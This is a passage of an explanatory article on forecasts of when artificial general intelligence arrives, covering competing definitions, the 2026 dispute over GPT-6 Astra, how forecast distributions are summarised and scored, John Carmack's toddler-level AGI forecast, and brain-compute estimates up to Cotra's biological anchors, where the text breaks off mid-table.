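# Expert and industry forecasts of when artificial general intelligence arrives

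## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of work, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and cannot transfer that skill to another. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 when discussing automated military production, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from about 2002. Several companies now name AGI as their goal. Researchers, company heads, survey respondents and professional forecasters have predicted arrival dates from 2027 to the second half of this century, and a few people think AGI already exists.

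Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about technology, but some arises because people use "AGI" to mean different events, or because a reader takes one year from a wide range and drops the condition attached to it.

### Three grades of definition

Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that there is no single agreed definition of AGI. Most definitions in use fall into three grades.

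Minimal AGI is a system that can do the everyday cognitive tasks of an ordinary person, such as reading, writing, planning a trip and working out an unfamiliar form. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a finer scale in 2023, on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them.

Economic definitions of AGI depend on which jobs AI can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others set the bar at all or nearly all jobs, and small changes in wording matter a good deal. A definition limited to "fully remote jobs" excludes plumbers and nurses. The largest surveys of AI researchers use roughly the standard "every task, better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes those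 jobs and adds a cost requirement.

A system meets the child-level grade if it can learn and be taught as a small child can, even if it lacks adult skills and knowledge. John Carmack, a games programmer turned AI researcher, used this comparison in his forecast for 2030. A system might draft contracts well but be unable to learn a new game from a patient teacher, or the reverse, so this grade is not simply an easier version of the other two.

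A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, expects AI systems to handle an average adult's screen-based tasks by 2031. She thinks AI that learns the way a child does will need a method nobody has found yet, which she expects by 2036. She expects machines to do nearly every job around 2048, once robots are cheap and reliable. Ines can truthfully say AGI will arrive in 2031, 2036 or 2048, depending on which of these she counts as AGI. Her answers can differ by seventeen years even though her view of the technology stays the same.

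Forecasters use "timelines" to mean the dates of several different events. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks milestones including the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). A SAR is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. A TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, but they gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The AI newsletter thezvi lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the first visible impact on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the day AIs are plainly in charge.

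### Whether AGI has already arrived

This problem of definition became a public quarrel in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentator's blog, quotes the personal view he gave when pressed: "I do think we're there". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

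Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In March he had told a podcaster that AGI had already been achieved with earlier systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus proposed ten requirements for AGI and thought Astra met one or two of them (Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reported the exchange). He also asked whether Huang has a financial incentive to declare AGI because he sells the chips, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a fair question, but Huang's incentives don't affect what Astra can do.

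The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation had tested Astra on puzzles designed to measure how quickly a system learns something new. Astra scored very high in one test set-up and much lower in another. The foundation's president called the result meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The consultancy Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived, though it criticised Huang for not defining his terms. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also accuses Marcus of changing the standard. He had helped write one published definition, then argued from a harder list, some of which looks more like superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human) than AGI.

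Forrester and Marcus can both be right, because Forrester is applying something close to the minimal grade and Marcus something well above it. The claim looks weak on OpenAI's own economic definition, which requires both breadth and autonomy. Astra did advance on autonomy. OpenAI reports that, once given a goal, it can fill out forms, build websites and troubleshoot software largely by itself. But it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. That figure settles little without a human score for comparison, though it would be surprising for a system that outperforms people at most paid work. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of tasks from 44 occupations, which comes closest to the wording of the Charter.

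The choice of definition used to have financial consequences. Until 27 April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. According to press accounts, the 2023 contract set the threshold at systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The two companies then removed the link between AGI and the payments, so Brockman's announcement in September had no effect on them and nobody had to rule on it. The model was out of date by early December, when thezvi, in *AI #197*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

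### A date is a summary of a distribution

Even when AGI is clearly defined, careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, and a headline date is one number taken from that distribution. Suppose that Ines writes out her probabilities for when AGI will arrive under the minimal definition.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
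| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 14% | 38% |
| 2030 | 11% | 49% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% |
| 2032 | 6% | 63% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 83% |
| 2041–2060 | 9% | 92% |
| After 2060, or never | 8% | |

Ines's median is 2031, the year in which the running total of her probabilities passes 50%. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. A newspaper report that she "predicts AGI in 2028" would be misleading, because she gives that year only a 16% chance. The median is later than the mode because her distribution is skewed toward later dates. AGI cannot arrive before now, but it could take decades. The thin stretches at either end of a distribution are its tails. Her late tail is heavy, with 17% on dates after 2040 or on never. Her forecast has no average date, because "never" has no year, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

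*AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI might develop, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 when the writing began. By publication his median was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing them would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That post, by another member of the team, suggests reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast". Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that basically the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

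Scenarios also give early dates for a more general reason. A scenario has to follow one course of events, and the most likely single course is usually one in which nothing unusual happens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* points out that wars, scandals and new laws can slow AI down by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. It places the most likely scenario at the end of 2027 and the median one around 2030 or 2031.

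Suppose a project has ten steps that normally take three months each, and every step has an independent one-in-five chance of taking a year instead. The most likely single sequence of events has no delays and ends after 30 months, but its probability is only 0.8^10, or about 11%. The median outcome has two delays and takes 48 months.

Mixing up the mode and the median also distorts how much a forecaster has changed position. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. Several newspapers compared the new, later figures with the old scenario date and reported a large retreat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* goes through this mistake outlet by outlet. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, if his earlier median of "2028" is counted as the middle of that year, but comparing his old mode with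 his new median makes the shift look like three and a half.

The same post separates the output of a computer model from what its builders believe "all things considered". In January 2026, Lifland put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than his group's model did because he thought the model left out ways AI would speed up hardware research and the wider economy.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a forecast's probability distribution over arrival dates should be very wide. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone who settles on a narrow range assumes that nearly all the others are mistaken. Many of them, including Kokotajlo, have broad distributions themselves. The argument is good, but when two experts are forecasting different events, their disagreement isn't evidence of how uncertain either date is.

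### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast of SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition might not be met. On the day Huang declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

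Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires two more numbers, the chance that the condition fails and the chance of the event if it does. Suppose the table above assumes no slowdown, so that Ines gives AGI a 57% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 on that condition. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would lower the chance of AGI by then to 10%. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 43%. The same beliefs therefore give her a conditional median of 2031 and a later unconditional median. If a slowdown does happen, nobody can judge the conditional forecast right or wrong, because its condition wasn't met.

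Forecasts are also often conditional on AGI arriving at all, or arriving before some cut-off, which makes the forecast date earlier. If Ines leaves out the 8% in her last row and takes the median of the rest, she gets 2030.

### How forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" had none. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

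A forecaster who gives an event 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than that. Because the error is squared, exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes 60% and reports 60% can expect 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the same person reports 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.33.

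The score is informative over many questions, where luck evens out, but the arrival of AGI is a single question. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance, another gives it 30%, and it arrives in 2038. The first scores 0.16 and the second 0.49. The second forecast could still have been sound, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and the result favours the first forecaster's view over the second's by only two to one. Nobody can make even this comparison until 2038, when the forecasts are no longer useful.

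Forecasters look for intermediate milestones that can be checked sooner. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but called for a more precise one, along with predictions for earlier dates so that outsiders could tell before the deadline whether events were on course.

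The AI Futures Project got a forecast of one such milestone wrong, by its own later estimate. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November the group estimated the factor at 1.7, based on a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. If that estimate is right, the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible, and the group found out in under three months instead of after decades. The estimate is uncertain because METR's central figure was a doubling of the pace from all causes, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

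Correctly predicting a milestone also counts only if the milestone is a step toward AGI, which people who doubt that present methods lead to AGI dispute.

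## John Carmack's forecast of toddler-level AGI by 2030

John Carmack was the lead programmer of the games *Doom* and *Quake*, ran his own small rocket company, and was chief technology officer of the virtual-reality firm Oculus. In November 2019 he announced that he would work on AGI, in a short statement preserved on Willison's weblog. He thought that AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference. In 2022 he founded Keen Technologies to pursue this work and raised $20 million.

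People often summarize John Carmack's forecast as toddler-level AGI by 2030. That level is an intermediate milestone, and Carmack thinks most of the remaining difficulty disappears once somebody reaches it.

### What Carmack predicted

Carmack gave his fullest account in early 2023, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. Three or four years earlier he had estimated a 50% chance of "clear signs of life" of AGI in 2030. After three years of research he had raised this to perhaps 60% and put the chance by 2050 at 95%. He used "signs of life" to mean a being, running on computers, that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a level with humans. It might not have much economic effect yet.

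The toddler came up near the end of the same interview, without a date. Carmack described a conscious being that "can't even do multiplication" but can learn, and that people can interact with and teach. He then said the path there was murky, and that it was "very likely" to happen in the 2030s. This is hard to reconcile with his 60% estimate for 2030. The two statements are consistent only if he expected the signs of life to appear in 2030 itself and thought they were unlikely to appear earlier, or if the statement about the 2030s referred to a later stage.

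Carmack had also discussed his timeline on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022, where he gave a 55–60% chance of signs of life "somewhere" in 2030, so the forecast was not limited to his own company. When Fridman asked what those signs would look like, Carmack gave the example of a toddler with a learning disability who can still enjoy a favourite television show or video game, and who learns in a recognisably human way.

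The usual summary of Carmack's forecast, toddler-level AGI by 2030, combines two answers from the Fridman conversation. He did not put "toddler" and "2030" in the same claim in either interview. Combining them is reasonable, because he later spoke of the signs of life and the toddler as arriving together. But the summary omits the roughly 40% chance he gave of missing the date. It also hides a difference between the interviews, since a being on par with humans is a much higher bar than a toddler who is struggling to learn.

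Toddler-level AI matters to Carmack because, unlike a child, a program could be returned to an earlier state and taught differently. Developmental psychologists and engineers could save a copy, teach two versions differently, keep the better one and repeat until they found a good curriculum. He told Fridman that at that point AGI would be "a done deal". He envisions the finished product as a "universal remote worker" that could do anything a person does through a computer. In the Dallas Innovates interview, he imagined customers renting "five Franks" and "10 Amys" from a cloud service, perhaps ten years on.

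Going from 0% at the start of 2023 to 60% at the end of 2030 requires a chance of about 11% in each year that the milestone has not yet arrived. Going from 60% to 95% over the next twenty years requires about 10% a year. Carmack therefore seems to expect a breakthrough at an unpredictable time, with roughly the same chance every year. On that reading, his median in 2023 was around the end of 2028, earlier than the 2030 date associated with him.

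Carmack did not calculate these odds from anything. He did give reasons for optimism, though, and it is possible to check them.

### A program that one person could write

Carmack expects the source code for AGI to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, compared with 20 to 30 million, by his count, for the Chrome browser. He argues from human DNA, which he correctly says holds less than a gigabyte of information. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it has four possible values, for a total of roughly 775 megabytes. He estimates that about 40 megabytes of this specifies the brain, and adds that it is not tightly coded. Since this small set of instructions produces human intelligence, he concludes that a small program could too.

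The genome argument by itself supports a limit of around a million lines of code, well above Carmack's tens of thousands. If a line averages 40 characters, 40 megabytes is about a million lines, and a program of 30,000 lines would take up 1.2 megabytes, or 3% of the space. To reach his lower figure, Carmack has to assume that nearly all of the brain's share of DNA is padding or deals with matters that a computer can ignore.

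Existing AI systems give him better evidence. He says the core logic of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) takes only thousands of lines of code, although both rest on large software frameworks. Almost all of such a system's knowledge is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so programmers did not have to type it in. DNA is comparable in that it works only inside a living cell, which already contains the machinery to read it.

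A more serious difficulty is that a short program can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours, and we can't infer from the program's length how long people will need. It is also unclear whether the brain's instructions mainly describe a general learning method. Infants grasp by three or four months that a hidden object still exists, and some psychologists think humans are born with systems for representing objects, space and number. Forty megabytes has plenty of room for such built-in knowledge, which researchers would have to rediscover or find a way for the machine to learn.

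If Carmack is right about the code, one person or a small team could write the program, which is why he thought it was worth trying with $20 million and a handful of researchers. This mainly affects who might succeed, and is no reason to expect AGI in 2030 rather than 2045.

### Brain connections and model parameters

On hardware, Carmack compared the number of connections in the brain, "maybe up to 100 trillion", with the number of parameters in GPT-3, which he put at 160 billion. He described the gap as "a factor of 500 more or so". His figures give a factor of 625, and OpenAI's published count of 175 billion parameters gives about 571. All three factors are close enough for a rough comparison, since they differ by less than the uncertainty about the number of connections.

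Whether a connection equals a parameter is much less certain. Carmack said only that they are "sort of similar". A parameter is one number that multiplies a signal. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, also passes on a signal more or less strongly, but its strength changes over milliseconds and over years, and depends on timing and the surrounding chemistry. Copying all of that would take several numbers per synapse. Carmack tends to think that fewer would be enough. He calls 500 "extremely pessimistic", because brains are slow and sloppy and do many things an AI doesn't need to do. He told Fridman that researchers have reasonable estimates for some of the brain's sensory processing, and that computers can do the same work with fewer weights.

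Either could be true, and parameter count is a poor guide to ability anyway. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed GPT-3 on most tests because it had trained on far more text. Researchers have tried to find a better measure by estimating how many operations the brain carries out per second.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, the full 100 trillion parameters would take up 200 terabytes. A leading AI chip of 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2,500 of them could have held the model. This agrees with what Carmack told Fridman, that running a human-level AGI would probably take thousands of GPUs (the graphics processors used for AI).

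He also wanted the system to respond about 30 times a second, so that it could take part in a video call. Each chip would then have to read its entire memory 30 times a second, or 2.4 terabytes per second, which was near the limit of the best chips at the time. But once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter in many conversations at once, so Carmack expected such a machine to run as a "clan" of 128 individuals for little more than the price of one.

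On this count, the hardware for a brain-sized model already exists, since AI companies now buy chips by the hundred thousand. However, Carmack guessed that an AGI might cost $1,000 an hour at first, and was confident that the cost would fall a thousandfold over "the next couple decades", which means halving every two years. At this rate, a 571-fold improvement takes about 18 years, so a system with the full 100 trillion parameters would not be as cheap to run as GPT-3 was in 2022 until around 2040. His expectation of "reasonably commonly available" hardware within a decade depends on AGI needing far fewer parameters than the brain has connections, or on customers willing to pay a lot.

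### Six missing insights

Carmack said in 2023 that the tools of deep learning would "almost certainly" lead to AGI. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units by adjusting their parameters to reduce error. But he believed that about half a dozen insights were still missing (fewer than six, he told Fridman). He thought each would fit on the back of an envelope and that the seeds of most were probably in old research papers. In his view, many ideas from the 1970s to the 1990s failed only because computers were too slow to try them properly.

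One gap Carmack named was that a language model turns input into output, whereas a living creature learns throughout its life and has memories, goals and plans. Another was that researchers had no way to combine different kinds of learning, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He suspected that one missing insight was a master reward that would make a system curious and lead it to set its own goals.

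If toddler-level AGI depends on six independent insights, all of them necessary, Carmack's 60% chance of reaching it by 2030 requires about a 92% chance of finding each one by then, since 0.92^6 is about 0.6. If each has an 80% chance, the total is only 26%. The total would be higher if finding one insight made the others easier to find, as it may. Even so, Carmack's 60% requires a lot of confidence about six ideas when, as he said himself, nobody knows what they are. The number six is also a guess, because people working on an unsolved problem usually can't see the obstacles beyond the first few.

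### Keen Technologies since 2023

In September 2023 Carmack began working with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Press reports of the event disagree on whether Sutton called AGI feasible. TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* reports that he said current techniques made it infeasible, while TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* reports that he said it seemed feasible.

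*John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), published by Sutton's institute in Alberta, Amii, gives a more careful account. It states that the two men were focused on "developing a genuine AI prototype by 2030", which would include establishing and documenting "AGI signs of life". This is a project target with no stated probability. A prototype with signs of life is also far from the "fully realized" AGI in TweakTown's headline.

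Carmack reported on progress in a 2025 talk. The slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, list six researchers, including himself and Sutton, and what he regarded as missteps: working at too low a level, putting off larger experiments for too long, and starting with video and Sega Master System games. The company had settled on Atari games, which are older and simpler. It was avoiding large language models because they "can know everything without learning anything". Carmack wanted a system that learns from one continuous stream of experience, as an animal does, rather than from a vast set of shuffled examples.

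The centrepiece of the talk was a robot that plays a real Atari. A camera watches the screen, motors push the joystick, and a program on a gaming laptop learns as it plays. Software had scored well on most Atari games years before, but in a simulator that waits for each move. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), which accompanies the recording of the talk, reports Carmack's complaint that AI researchers are too comfortable with such "turn-based" simulations. A real console keeps running while the program computes its next move, and the camera and motors add more delay.

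The robot learned to play decently within a few hours. Some of the programs that performed best in simulation did badly once Carmack's team added a delay. The hardest part of the project was reading the score off the screen.

In 2022 Carmack told Fridman that AGI doesn't need a physical body, and that he would almost dismiss anyone who made one central to their plans. He later used a robot, but called it "kind of a stunt" in his slides. It showed him the importance of delay and of time that doesn't stop, both of which a good simulation can include.

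In the slides, Carmack noted that AI programs often gain nothing from earlier games, whereas a child who has played twenty video games usually picks up the twenty-first quickly. He cited Gato, a DeepMind system that learned a new game more effectively from scratch than by building on what it already had. Learning several games one after another was also much harder than learning them side by side, because each new game can overwrite what was learned from the last. Building on earlier learning and retaining it are close to the abilities that make a toddler teachable. Carmack sounded much less sure than "almost certainly" when he asked on one slide, "Are neural nets and backprop even the right thing?" Backprop, or backpropagation, is the procedure by which deep learning works out how to adjust each parameter.

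Javed, Modayil and colleagues, including Sutton and Carmack, published the full account of the robot, *Physical Atari*, in June 2026. It describes a system that anyone can build for under $1,000 and that ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. They confirmed that programs can learn directly on the robot. They also found that small differences between the conditions during learning and later use could make performance much worse, whereas a toddler who has learned a game can still play it when the light changes.

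A month later Sutton left, along with Khurram Javed, the first-named researcher on the Atari work. They founded Oak Lab to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton praised Carmack and described his own path as only "slightly different". But Sutton also called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", and asked for "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". This matters for Carmack's forecast because his most eminent collaborator thinks the existing methods need rebuilding, whereas Carmack expected to add six ideas to them. Carmack has carried on, and in February 2026 he mentioned sitting down to his AI research "every day" in a video covered by PC Gamer's *John Carmack reflects on the hardware that made Wolfenstein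 3D*.

None of this refutes a forecast about what anyone in the world might achieve by 2030, but the forecast becomes less likely as time passes without success. Suppose someone still held Carmack's odds from early 2023, treated them as a constant yearly chance, and judged at the end of 2026 that the signs of life had not yet appeared. With half of the eight years gone, they should now put the chance of those signs appearing by the end of 2030 at about 37%. The drop would be smaller for someone who had always expected most of the chance to come late in the decade, as chips improved. It would also be smaller for someone who thinks recent AI progress has brought toddler-level AGI closer, though whether it has is hard to judge without a way to recognise such a system.

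### How to recognise a toddler

Long before Carmack, Alan Turing proposed building a child's mind first in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. He thought programming an adult mind directly was too hard, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easy to program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's, and he discussed teaching by reward and punishment. He also thought the machine could do without legs or eyes. Turing's proposal contains nearly all of Carmack's plan, including the small program. Carmack mainly adds the ability to copy the child and rewind it.

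Turing's test does not suit his child machine, because it depends on adult conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A real toddler could not type the answers, while a language model can imitate a toddler's chatter without learning anything from the exchange. Carmack's criteria are no easier to apply. One is that "most people recognize" the being as conscious, but some people already believe this of chatbots and others will never believe it of any machine. A usable test needs tasks, scores and a comparison group of children.

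Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *BabyVision*, a vision test with 388 questions of 22 types. They used visual puzzles of the sort found in books for children under 12 and in standard developmental tests, such as following a tangled line, finding two identical shapes or counting stacked blocks. They excluded images that needed much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts working separately had to agree on each answer.

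Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best-scoring AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. Scores varied widely by question type.

| Type of question | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the two identical shapes | 80% | 26.5% |
| Trace a path through a maze | 95% | 30% |
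| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |
| Follow lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% |

The comparison with children is based on less data. Eighty pupils from one school, twenty each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a shortened, 20-question version of the test. Most of the models scored well below the average 3-year-old. Gemini did better than the 3-year-olds but trailed the 6-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or four questions. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes AI makes than to how far behind children it is now.

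The results do count against Carmack's 2023 claim that deep learning could already do everything a 2-year-old can do in perception. He was thinking of tasks such as telling a cat from a dog, which computers could not do in the 1990s. Naming what is in a picture is a different skill from following one line among several.

Chen and colleagues trace many of the failures to models putting images into words. In one puzzle, winding lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini described a route down the left side, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but it switched to another line at a crossing and ended up with two of the bins swapped. People follow the line with their eyes, whereas a model that turns the picture into a description loses the exact curve and cannot recover it by reasoning afterwards.

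This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The same researchers gave 280 of the puzzles to three models that answer by drawing on the image. The best got 18.3% right, and all three scored zero on mazes. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the models and the marking scheme were different, but being able to answer without words clearly did not solve the problem.

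A system can do research mathematics and still fail a maze from a children's book, partly because mathematics is already written in symbols, the form that language models handle best. Models also have an enormous amount of mathematics to learn from, and a computer can check many of the answers, so training can reward the correct ones. Carmack told Fridman in 2022 that machines were already superhuman at any narrow task with a clear formula for scoring mistakes, and much of mathematics comes close to that. People rarely write down how to follow a moving line by eye, because children can do it before they can talk, so models have little text from which to learn it.

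Having a skill is also different from being able to learn a new one. A language model's underlying network normally stops changing when training ends, although the model can use what a person tells it during a conversation and products can save notes for later. A model might prove a new theorem with skills from training and still be unable to learn a new skill over a week of lessons. BabyVision does not measure this ability to learn after training. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles until it matched the adults' scores, without making it any easier to teach.

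The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, comes closer to measuring how well machines learn. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while GPT-3 trained on more than two thousand times as many. The organisers test the models on grammar and understanding, for example by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a faulty one.

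The best entries in BabyLM's first year outperformed some models trained on far more text, which suggests that learning from a childlike amount of language is possible. Many entrants tried ordering the material from easy to hard, but this mostly brought little benefit. That is mildly discouraging for Carmack's hope of finding an ideal curriculum, although the system he has in mind would be very different. BabyLM models also learn only from text, without anyone talking to them, showing them things or correcting them.

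Carmack sketched the closest thing to a test of his forecast in the 2025 slides. A program would play eight Atari games in turn, cycling through the set three times, with about 400,000 frames per game each round. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is under two hours per game each round and about 44 hours in total. Only the last round would count. A program would score well by remembering each game while learning the next and by getting better at learning games in general.

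The sketch omits teaching, although the main feature of Carmack's toddler-level AGI is that a person can teach it. In a fuller test, someone who did not build the system would teach it a game new to it and check a week later what it had retained.

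## Forecasts from computing power

Carmack compared the brain with GPT-3 by counting connections. Other researchers estimate how many operations per second the brain performs. Since the 1970s, some of them have used these estimates to predict when human-level AI will arrive, by extending the trend in hardware to the date when a machine that powerful becomes affordable.

### The brain's computing power

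To estimate the brain's computing power, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina.

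Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power rose over time, and his dates for human-level AI moved later. In the 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people thought this horribly pessimistic, because AI researchers' computers managed about a million. In 1988 he projected human-level AI for around 2010. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected the necessary hardware to be in cheap machines in the 2020s. But his *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with that much computing power will start to rival human intelligence, so he was now allowing a couple of decades or more between the hardware and the intelligence.

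In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted that simulations of parts of the brain implied a figure of 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, and he used 10^16 to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020 and machines to match human intelligence about nine years later, by 2029, a date he had first given in 1999. He also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a strict Turing test, in which three judges each question the candidates for two hours.

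The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method starts from the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses each second. Reproducing the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work), which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a shorter post, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he judged 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough.

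Some estimates are far higher. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses AI researcher Tim Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, which he concluded computers would not reach this century. The estimates differ mainly because people disagree about how much of a nerve cell's internal activity a program has to copy.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Hardware that reaches it, at peak speed |
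|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | One gaming graphics card, about $1,600 in 2022 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | Ten H100s |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | A million H100s |

Moravec correctly forecast that a machine capable of 10^14 operations per second would become cheap in the 2020s. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic, since $1,000 bought roughly 10^14 operations per second in 2020, about a hundredth of what he expected. These are peak speeds, which somewhat overstate usable performance because real programs rarely reach them. Memory is a tighter limit than speed for a model with as many parameters as the brain has connections.

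Even so, by every estimate in the table except Dettmers's, AI companies have for years had enough computing power to run a brain-sized program, but they didn't have the program. Developers now make their programs by training models, which takes far more computing than running them. A forecast based on hardware therefore needs an estimate of the computing that training requires.

### Cotra's biological anchors

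In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model". She warned that the report's numbers were "very much in flux". If people ran many copies of a transformative model, it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra defined this target by its effects, so it differs slightly from AGI. Her estimate is also for when training becomes affordable, and a developer might not train the model until later.

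Cotra first estimated how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the answer, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors", and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the values in its guide *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Basis of comparison | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
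| Lifetime | One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level computing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
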